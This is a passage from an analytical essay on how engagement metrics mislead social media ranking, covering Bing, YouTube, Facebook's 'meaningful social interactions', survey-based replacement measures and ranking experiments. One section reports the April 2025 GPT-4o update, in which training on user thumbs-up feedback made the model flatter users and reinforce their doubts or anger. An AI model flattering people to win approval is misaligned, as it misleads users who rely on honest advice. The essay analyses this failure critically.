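Neither study varied how a feed ranks posts. A chronological Instagram could also be habit-forming, and could trap people as long as their friends were on it. The two results refute the general claim that whatever brings people back must be good for them, but they don't show whether the extra visits that ranking produces are worth less than the rest. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed and later ask both groups how much they would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, to leave by themselves and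 to leave together with their friends. If ranking makes a feed more valuable, the ranked group should ask for more in both cases. If it mostly strengthens habits or the fear of missing out, the ranked group might ask for more to leave by themselves but also be willing to pay more for everyone to leave.

### Why null results are hard to read

Trials that ask people to use social media less tend to find larger effects on wellbeing than trials that change how feeds are ranked. After Babel, a newsletter whose contributors argue that social media harms teenagers, cites a 2026 analysis of 35 experiments with 7,160 participants, mostly of college age. In these experiments, giving up or cutting down on social media for at least a week reduced symptoms of depression by 0.21 standard deviations and of anxiety by 0.27. Participants know they are using social media less, and many probably expect to feel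 better, which may account for some of the improvement.

Studies that follow people over time without changing what they do are harder to interpret. If such a study finds little link between changes in people's social media use and their later life satisfaction, a link in one direction may have hidden a link in the other. For example, people may use social media more when they have more friends to talk to. A collective trap, in which everyone would gain by leaving together but nobody gains by leaving alone, could also produce this result, because one person's change in use would barely affect her satisfaction.

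Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. We should expect effects of about this size even if the trials of giving up social media are right. If stopping altogether improves wellbeing by 0.2 SD and the benefit is proportional to the time saved, a chronological feed that cuts use by 20% would improve wellbeing by 0.04 SD.

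Detecting such small effects requires very large samples. The next table shows how many people an experiment with two equal groups needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| True effect | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 800 |
| 0.1 SD | 3,100 |
| 0.05 SD | 12,600 |
| 0.02 SD | 78,500 |

Researchers can reduce the required sample sizes by asking the same questions before and after the experiment. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, half as many people are enough. Even so, the 1,200 people who started on X's chronological feed were far too few to detect an effect of 0.05 SD on wellbeing, as were the 384 people in the toxicity experiment who could be matched to the final survey.

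A small average effect can also matter. If wellbeing is normally distributed and everyone's falls by 0.05 SD, the share of people below what used to be the bottom-tenth cutoff rises from 10% to 10.9%. On a platform with 100 million users, that is 900,000 more people. A harm of 0.5 SD to one user in ten, with no effect on the rest, would also average 0.05 SD. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most viewers but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. These examples don't show that the harm exists, and an experiment that cannot detect a harm of 0.05 SD would also miss a benefit of that size.

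Effects may also cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed brought more political and untrustworthy content but less incivility. If the added content made people more hostile and the drop in incivility made them less so, average hostility could stay the same. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes chronological ordering as a diffuse intervention for this reason, and instead re-ranks only posts likely to polarise people. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, a company may also change its ranker partway through an experiment without telling the researchers.

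Experiments do give clear answers to some questions. Ranking changes often affect what people report having seen or experienced on the platform, and one platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". It had found that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that raising their general wellbeing was very hard. This gives companies a reason to measure specific experiences. It also means that a null result on life satisfaction is weak evidence that a change did nothing.

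These experiments change what one person sees but leave everyone around her as they were, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. Her friends still have ranked feeds, and creators still write for the ranker. This matters because, in the toxicity experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, by about 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, each user would also benefit because the people she follows would write less toxic posts.

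The size of that second gain can be roughly estimated. Average toxicity in what people saw fell by 73%, and toxicity in what they wrote fell by 25% to 30%, or about 0.34% to 0.41% for each 1% fall in exposure. If this ratio also holds for small changes and everyone reacts in the same way, a platform-wide measure that directly reduced exposure by 10% would make people's own posts about 4% less toxic. That would reduce exposure again, and the cycle would repeat until the total reduction reached 15% to 17%. An experiment on a few hundred scattered users would measure only the first 10%.

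The part of the effect that these experiments miss could be even larger for engagement ranking as a whole, because creators have had years to adapt to what the ranker rewards. An experiment that switched whole schools or towns at once, so that friends changed feeds together, would capture some of this missing effect, but not the part that comes from creators elsewhere.

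## Company records of metrics that went wrong

Companies can run experiments that outside researchers cannot, including some that last for years, and they hear from publishers and political parties that tailor their content to the companies' ranking algorithms. Company records cover some of what the published experiments miss, but they are not representative. Much of the public evidence about Facebook comes from Frances Haugen, a former member of its Civic Integrity team, who leaked more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the documents that the news site Gizmodo has published, after outside experts helped it remove personal details and other sensitive material. The collection probably over-represents problems, because Haugen's team looked for them and a whistleblower has little reason to copy reports of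 success.

Companies' own accounts have the opposite bias, because companies choose which figures to release. They also rarely include sample sizes or margins of error. A failure appears in leaks or official posts only if somebody noticed it, so the cases below show how metrics fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### A fault that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave some users very poor search results during an experiment. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so the bug looked like a great success by those measures. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to pursue them.

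When a fault in Bing gave people poor results, they had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked more relevant by comparison. Users wanted to find answers quickly, and Bing wanted to keep them as customers. Kohavi and colleagues compare the fault to a shop raising its prices, which earns more for a while and then loses customers to its competitors. It is an inference that Bing would later have lost users in the same way, but a safe one.

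The fault acted by accident like a randomised experiment, which can reveal a causal failure, because it changed only the quality of the results, and only for some users. Nobody was trying to raise the number of searches at the time. Across ordinary days, searches and satisfaction might well have risen together, since people who like a search engine use it more.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the total into parts:

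searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A session begins with a search and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and searches per session can change. Suppose a typical Bing user has 10 sessions a month with 2 searches in each, or 20 searches. If poor results reduce her sessions to 9.5 but raise the searches in each to 2.32 because she struggles to find what she wants, her total rises to about 22, a gain of about 10%.

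Bing made sessions per user central to how it judges experiments, because it reasoned that satisfied people come back more often. Revenue still counts, but a team should raise it without reducing sessions. Searches per session are harder to use, because a fall can mean people found their answer sooner or gave up.

Sessions per user is also a proxy. Someone who fails to find a train timetable, goes to lunch and tries again starts a second session, so a bad result can raise this measure too. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count completed tasks, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and another began. They also had to assume that better results attract new users, which an experiment with fixed groups cannot test.

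Bing's problem was easier to recognise than it would be on a feed. Someone who needs four searches to find a timetable has clearly had a worse time than someone who needs one, but watching four videos may be better or worse than watching one.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, when the team valued views above everything else. According to Business Insider, engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views soared. The team then noticed that people often switched quickly between videos instead of finishing longer ones. In a later post, YouTube gave the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a thumbnail that appears to show the match, but the video is of a fan talking about it in his bedroom, and the next one she tries is of another fan. A system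 that maximises clicks would count both videos as successes, even though she hasn't found the highlights.

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that the company would give more weight to time watched, although clicks would still count. It compared the old system to recommending a television programme because many people had landed on it while changing channels. Views fell by 20% as soon as the new system started, so a company that judged the change by its old proxy would have reversed it.

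A few months after the announcement, YouTube reported that viewing time had risen immediately and was still rising, and took this as a sign that people were happier with what they found. But viewing time should rise when a site starts to rank by viewing time, whether or not anyone is happier, so the increase cannot show that the new proxy was better. The long-term rise in retention that Cunningham and colleagues report is more independent evidence, because the formula did not include retention. YouTube also had a commercial reason to welcome longer viewing. It wanted to compete with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day, and more viewing meant more revenue for creators.

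By then some creators had begun making their videos shorter, so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had begun making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire, because the system rewarded videos for lengthening the whole visit, not for their own length. Rewarding longer visits may have discouraged padding, but it made the proxy worse for the viewer with the leaking tap, who leaves after a two-minute video.

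YouTube later conceded that watch time has its own faults. In a post about recommendations, the company says it does not want viewers to regret their time, and gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe. It now also surveys viewers, and counts time as "valued" only if they give the video four or five stars. The surveys did not necessarily replace watch time. Fortune (2019) reported that the company declined to comment on newer internal metrics and did not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

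### Quality scores and the length of a test

A short test can mislead even a company that cares only about viewing. Cunningham and colleagues report two experiments with quality scores in which the early and late results had opposite signs.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and was higher than in the holdout after three months |
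| Facebook removes some quality scores for a random group of users | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

In both cases, the proxy was engagement over the first few weeks and the goal was use of the site over a longer period. If the companies had relied on launch tests of one or two weeks, YouTube would probably have kept promoting trashy videos and Facebook would probably have abandoned some of its quality scores.

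Claims Journal's *Google’s Secret ‘Trashy Video’ AI Cleans Up YouTube Homepage* (2019), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reports that people clicked on clips of fights and painful falls, but that these clips also drove some users away from the homepage. YouTube trained a classifier to recognise such clips, using viewer reports, likes, dislikes and data on how long people kept watching. It continued to use watch time alongside the resulting quality score.

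The public accounts of this work differ. In its post, YouTube says that demoting tabloid-type content increased watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and does not mention an earlier drop. That could describe the later part of the same experiment, but someone who read only the post would think that watch time had risen from the start. A Google spokeswoman told Bloomberg that YouTube had widely introduced its clickbait classifier in 2016, while a former employee said that the trashy-video classifier was widely used only after scandals over children's videos in 2017. Google also told marketers that watch time on the homepage and app had grown tenfold in three years. The classifier was not responsible for all of that growth, because people with smartphones were increasingly opening YouTube directly instead of watching its videos on other sites.

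In Facebook's experiment, the company called the group with fewer quality scores its "minimal integrity holdout". The scores that made the most difference were those for clickbait and for "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Without these scores in the formula, users at first saw slightly more posts and were more active on most measures. They may have started to visit less only after following many disappointing links.

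A longer test helps, but its average can still mislead. In an invented example, removing a quality score raises users' activity by 0.4% in the first month, and the effect falls by 0.1 percentage points each month. By the sixth month, these users are 0.1% less active than other users, but their average activity over the six months is still 0.15% higher. A team judged on that average would get credit for a change that had already begun to do harm. The average would reach zero only after nine months. Companies usually judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months, which is far shorter than two years.

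The Facebook result is among the best evidence that a company can overoptimise engagement even for its own purposes. In a randomised experiment, Facebook moved the formula closer to pure engagement, and people eventually used the site less. The evidence is second-hand, however, because the figure for the first month comes from a leaked document and the later result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how large the later drop was. Neither experiment shows whether users were happier, because both measured only how much people used the site.

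### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He cited research that passively watching video and other media was worse for wellbeing than interacting with people. He said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from the leaked documents that the company had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Employees feared that users might eventually leave, though they never established why activity had fallen.

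The new measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI), was thus a proxy for both closer, healthier relationships for users and more activity for the company. Facebook scored each interaction as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

It multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group, and arranged the feed to maximise the total.

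Facebook's metric could give a long insult the same 30 points as a long comment to a grieving friend. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, and many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments would have earned 480,000 points before any multiplier, the same as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", while its videos and its articles about animals or self-care struggled to reach people.

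#### What the company found

Tests in August 2018 suggested the change had served the company's goal. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The change also benefited users. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and people found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

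When Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, and concluded that weighting reshares heavily made angry voices louder. A team of data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news.

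Part of the failure was there from the start, because a count of comments includes quarrels as well as conversations. Facebook's researchers also gathered evidence that the new formula had changed what people posted. In an April 2019 report, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

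Campbell's version of the law requires evidence that relying on a measure damages the activity it was meant to track. A holdout group could not provide this evidence, because users kept on the old formula also see the angrier posts that the new formula encourages.

However, the evidence comes mostly from people with a stake in the matter. Politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm when their own campaigns turn nasty. Peretti also had reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Still, he criticised the kind of post that had worked best for him, and political parties in different countries described a similar incentive.

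Constella Intelligence, an outside risk protection firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate increased by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the conflict itself could have made people angrier and the period began before Zuckerberg's announcement.

#### Attempts to repair the measure

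In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who neither knows nor follows the original author. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the formula that promoted a post to a user if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it.

Suppose Ana shares a rumour with Ben, who is likely to share it with 200 friends. An ordinary engagement ranker would predict how Ben himself would respond. Downstream MSI also gave the rumour extra points for the arguments it might start among his friends, so it could rise in Ben's feed for reasons that had little to do with what he wanted to read.

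In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for posts about health and civic matters slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. By her account, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to improve people's relationships, but protecting the metric was now a reason to reject a fix for the spread of false content. The decision makes more sense if the company's goal was activity, which MSI still seemed to serve.

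Cameron and colleagues also list an announcement of a change at Facebook that used predicted anger to reduce the influence of angry reactions on ranking.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Cunningham and colleagues quote a statement that it removed "all weight" it had given to those two predictions when promoting civic posts. The change came more than three years after Zuckerberg's announcement and covered only one part of the feed. Two other platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop also used modified rankings for civic and health content, so Facebook was not the only company to find engagement a particularly poor guide for such content.

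#### The company's defence

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that any algorithm risks promoting content that some users find objectionable or harmful. He said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. He also said Facebook had changed its treatment of political posts because, for sensitive subjects, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

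Stone is right that the documents cannot show that Facebook caused political division, but Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties had responded to it. Backstrom's answer addresses that claim better. If people exploit every formula, the useful comparison is between MSI and other formulas Facebook could have used, including the one MSI replaced. The surveys and memos provide some of that comparison, but they contain no estimate of how much angrier the feed became.

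### The most popular posts

Other internal work looked for a level at which high engagement became a bad sign. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to a 2020 analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, posts with very high reach had more "bad" ratings and fewer "good" ones than the average post, especially those in the top 1% to 2% by reach.

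These ratings concern society's goal, since a reader may enjoy a post and still think it is bad for the world. The pattern fits extremal failure, in which the proxy stops being a good guide at its highest values, but it could also have other causes. Posts that reach millions of people go well beyond their authors' friends, and strangers may judge the same post more harshly. Facebook could have tested this explanation by showing a random sample of ordinary posts to strangers and asking them the same question.

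Companies also need to be careful with this kind of data because the ranker decides which posts appear in it. Suppose there are four posts, one for each combination of high or low engagement and high or low quality, so that engagement and quality are unrelated. A feed that uses both measures might show every post except the one that is low on both.

| Post | Engagement | Quality | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
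| A | High | High | Yes |
| B | High | Low | Yes |
| C | Low | High | Yes |
| D | Low | Low | No |

Among the three posts shown, the correlation between engagement and quality is −0.5. An analyst with data only on these posts would wrongly conclude that engaging posts tend to be bad. A 2019 Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low in quality. It could have the same problem if it covered only posts that people had seen.

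The same objection is less damaging to the ratings of the most popular posts. A ranker that rewards quality should make the most widely seen posts better than average, but they were rated worse than average despite Facebook's quality scores.

Some of the most popular material came from people who had learned which posts the ranker promoted. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied posts that had already attracted high engagement, so they didn't need to know anything about their readers' lives.

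Zuckerberg wrote more generally in 2018 that posts tend to attract more engagement the closer they come to the limit of what Facebook allows, even from people who later say they disliked them. If that is right, banning the worst posts does not solve the problem, because the most engaging posts that remain will tend to be those just inside the limit. Zuckerberg had access to Facebook's data and little reason to exaggerate the fault, but his single sentence does not show how large the effect was or which kinds of post it applied to.

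In 2021 YouTube, by contrast, said it had no evidence that borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules, was more engaging on average than other content. As an example, it wrote that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than videos saying it is round. That comparison is weak, because views depend on how often the system recommends a video, and YouTube had been demoting borderline content since 2019. It credits that policy with a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. Facebook and YouTube may also both be right about their own sites, because YouTube's examples are mainly misinformation, while a post that comes close to breaking Facebook's rules might contain nudity or an insult.

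### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and could also reinforce their doubts, stoke their anger or encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

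OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how OpenAI used that feedback in training.

During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, like a term in a feed's ranking formula. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

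Suppose an honest answer to someone with a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The primary signal always scores the honest answer higher, and its weight never changes. But once the weight on approval passes 0.4, training reinforces flattery instead. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.

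The company said its goal was an assistant that helps people explore ideas and make decisions. User approval is often a reasonable proxy for that, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a person who asks for advice may approve of an answer before finding out whether the advice was good. Experiments with simulated users had already shown that models trained on approval can learn to tell people what they want to hear.

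#### Why the tests missed it

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. A small group of users also tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. But some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to delay an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later described this as the wrong call.

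The test on users was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's preferences between two answers, and how much they used the assistant. A model that had learned to please people in the short term should do well on all of these. YouTube had the same problem when it treated a rise in watch time as evidence that ranking by watch time worked. The testers' impressions were less precise, but their job was to judge the model against OpenAI's written principles, so they had a chance of catching a fault that users rewarded. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had no test for it that could have delayed a release.

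The two accounts do not establish how much of the fault was due to the thumbs-up signal. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though not generally, as far as it knew. Retraining the same model without the thumbs-up signal and comparing the two would give a clearer answer, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

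OpenAI first restored the earlier model. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good, and to give some volunteers early access. In its first account, it said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which may be the hardest promise to keep. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every two to two and a half months, so a three-month measure of satisfaction would be ready only after the next update was due.

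## Trials of replacement measures

A feed has to score a post before the user sees it, so any replacement for engagement must be quick to predict, and is therefore also a proxy. Companies and researchers have tried survey answers, complaints, approval from opposing camps and users' own descriptions of what they want. Each could fail in a different way once a feed optimises it.

### Asking about single posts

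Hardly anyone answers an item-level survey, so a company that wants to rank by the answers has to predict most of them.

1. The site asks a question about a small random sample of the posts people see, such as whether a post was worth their time.
2. It trains a model to predict the answers from data about the user, the post and the likely engagement.
3. The model predicts an answer for every user and every candidate post.
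4. The predicted answer enters the ranking formula with its own weight.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. The surveys have an advantage over likes and reports because they use random sampling, while most likes and reports come from a small number of very active people.

The predictions are weak. One platform told the workshop that they typically correlate at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If both are normally distributed, about 64% of the posts in the top tenth of predictions would get an above-average answer, compared with 50% of all posts. The gain on any one post is small, but it could add up over hundreds. The predictions are weak partly because the answers are inconsistent, since someone who rates the same post twice may rate it differently. Several platforms also found that a single model predicted answers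 better for some subjects than for others.

The predictions also depend on engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for short videos that takes the main ranker's predictions as inputs and learns how they relate to answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The survey is therefore partly a way of choosing the weights on likes, shares and watch time, which is still useful because companies otherwise have to guess them.

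Meta's earlier rules of thumb for spotting a user's interests were correct for 48% of the videos they picked out, compared with 63% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention and more niche videos, a combination that the PEAR model predicts for a patient company. The rise in ratings shows that the new model's predictions hold up when the feed uses them, but it cannot show that the survey question was a good one, because Meta trained the model on the same question. The announcement gives no margins of error or test duration.

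#### What to ask

The workshop's participants had often found that people give different answers about whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others, or about whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether something was "worth your time" sets a low bar. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through three levels of good to "absolutely outstanding".

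This sensitivity gives a company considerable control over what its users appear to want. Several platforms tested wordings until they found questions whose answers correlated with their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have said that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. A company can defend this as a search for the question that best captures a goal it already holds, but answers to a question chosen this way are weak evidence that users share the goal.

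In 2020 Facebook began ranking political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer when asked whether a post was "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12% during a 15-day test. The result is encouraging because a measure of users' own goals also served society's goal, even though nobody had asked users about accuracy. However, it comes from an internal document, and the test was short and covered only political content.

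If a feed relies heavily on predicted survey answers, it will tend to pick posts for which the model's prediction is too high. Surveys are a good defence against this, because the company can ask a fresh random sample of the people who see the posts it now promotes. If their answers fall short of the predictions, the model needs retraining. Repeating the survey would not expose a fault in the question itself, since readers may sincerely consider a false rumour worth their time.

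### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, surveyed users directly about retention. They asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, and asked other users one of two older questions. They then tested whether adding a person's answer to a baseline model that already used her recent behaviour helped to predict whether she would watch videos there the next day.

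| Information in the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, content and demographics | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question made a significant difference. The result for the interests question seems to conflict with Meta's claim that ranking by it improved retention on Reels, but both could be true. A person's answer about one video may be a weak predictor of whether they return the next day, while slightly better matching over hundreds of videos may still bring them back more often.

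The team then built a simple model to predict the new answer for any user and video. The feed raised a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, lowered it if the chance was below 38%, and otherwise left it alone. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%). For someone who opens the app 30 times a month, that is about one extra visit in nine years, but across a billion such users it would be nine million extra visits a month. Reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

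The gap between the five-point gain in prediction and the tiny gain in visits makes sense. The prediction test used people's real answers, whereas the feed uses only predicted answers, based on behaviour and content data much like those in the baseline model. The real answers may also reflect the user more than the video, since a person with a strong habit can truthfully say that she will be back, whatever she has just watched.

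The question looks promising as a proxy for the company's goal, but less convincing as a proxy for the user's considered satisfaction, because people also return to apps they wish they used less. A feed that optimised it hard might favour stories that break off before the end, since viewers would very likely come back for the next part. Bakhshi and colleagues subtitle their paper "Capturing Long-Term User Value", but they acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day experiment do not establish effects on longer-run value.

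Pinterest has tried a related measure that needs no survey. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes a system that links the images people save to their later visits to those images, then ranks related images partly by how likely they are to bring someone back. The number of active users rose by 0.1%. People were more likely to revisit attractive subjects, which suggests that the measure might undervalue pages that people save, use and no longer need, such as instructions for fixing a leaking tap.

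### Negative feedback

A button that means "show me less of this" avoids some of the ambiguity of a click. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends treating users' explicit controls and settings as the most robust guide to long-term value where such data exist, but accepts that only a fraction of users adopt them. At most platforms in the workshop, that fraction was no more than a few per cent. Users who don't use a control are not necessarily content. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

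In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict how likely a user was to dislike a post. It used light forms of negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, even though negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. According to the leaked analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, adding this prediction to the ranking cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. In surveys, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. The survey results matter because the model was not trained to raise them.

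If complaints reduce a post's reach, people have a reason to complain about posts they don't want others to see. A 2019 study found that Twitter users reported and dismissed tweets to help their own accounts or causes. Platforms respond by capping the influence of complaints, or by giving each user a trust score that decides whether a complaint reduces a post's reach immediately or goes to a human reviewer. Honest dislike can also cause problems. In Milli and colleagues' audit, the timeline built from users' stated preferences removed mostly tweets from the other political side, and a feed that avoids what each user dislikes might do the same.

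### Approval from people who usually disagree

Diverse approval, also called bridging-based ranking, favours items that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. In an invented example, 800 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning users rate two comments.

| Comment | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Overall approval | Lower of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
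| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Ranking by total approval puts A first because the left has more members, while ranking by approval from the less favourable side puts B first. Under the second method, organised supporters cannot raise A's rank just by turning out in greater numbers, but they could if enough of them posed as members of the other side.

A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. They drew less engagement with bullying and contained more helpful and respectful language. Complaints are also more trustworthy when they come from many different kinds of people. Facebook could use such negative reactions to identify people who wrote poor content, which raised survey ratings of quality by more than 2%.

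Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, applies diverse approval to short notes that Twitter users write to correct or add context to posts. The system identifies the division that most separates people over a particular tweet and favours notes supported on both sides. Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that these notes scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information. But rating a correction is a narrower task than choosing entertainment, so success with notes does not show that a whole feed should work this way.

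Agreement can also be a poor guide, because both sides may believe the same falsehood or dislike the same minority, and one side may never approve of a true report that embarrasses it. If a feed strongly rewarded approval from people with different views, creators might learn to avoid any subject on which people disagree. A feed of recipes and stories about rescued dogs would score very well without helping citizens to argue better.

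### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of such ideas ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers, three of which had won a peer-reviewed competition. A browser extension intercepted the posts a platform was about to show and sent their text to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts. All feeds, including the control group's, had the same half-second delay, so participants could not tell from the speed which group they were in.

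| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Down, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied partisan stereotypes | Down, not significant |
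| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Down, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points, partly because people cooled towards their own side. Stray and colleagues compare the fall in polarisation with two and a half years of its long-term increase in the United States. They found no significant effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy or support for political violence.

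The polarisation result is less secure than it looks because the researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance. If ten independent outcomes are tested at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant when nothing has changed. The polarisation result was significant at the 5% level but apparently not at the 1% level. In its favour, all five estimates are in the same direction, and two earlier experiments found similar reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 points.

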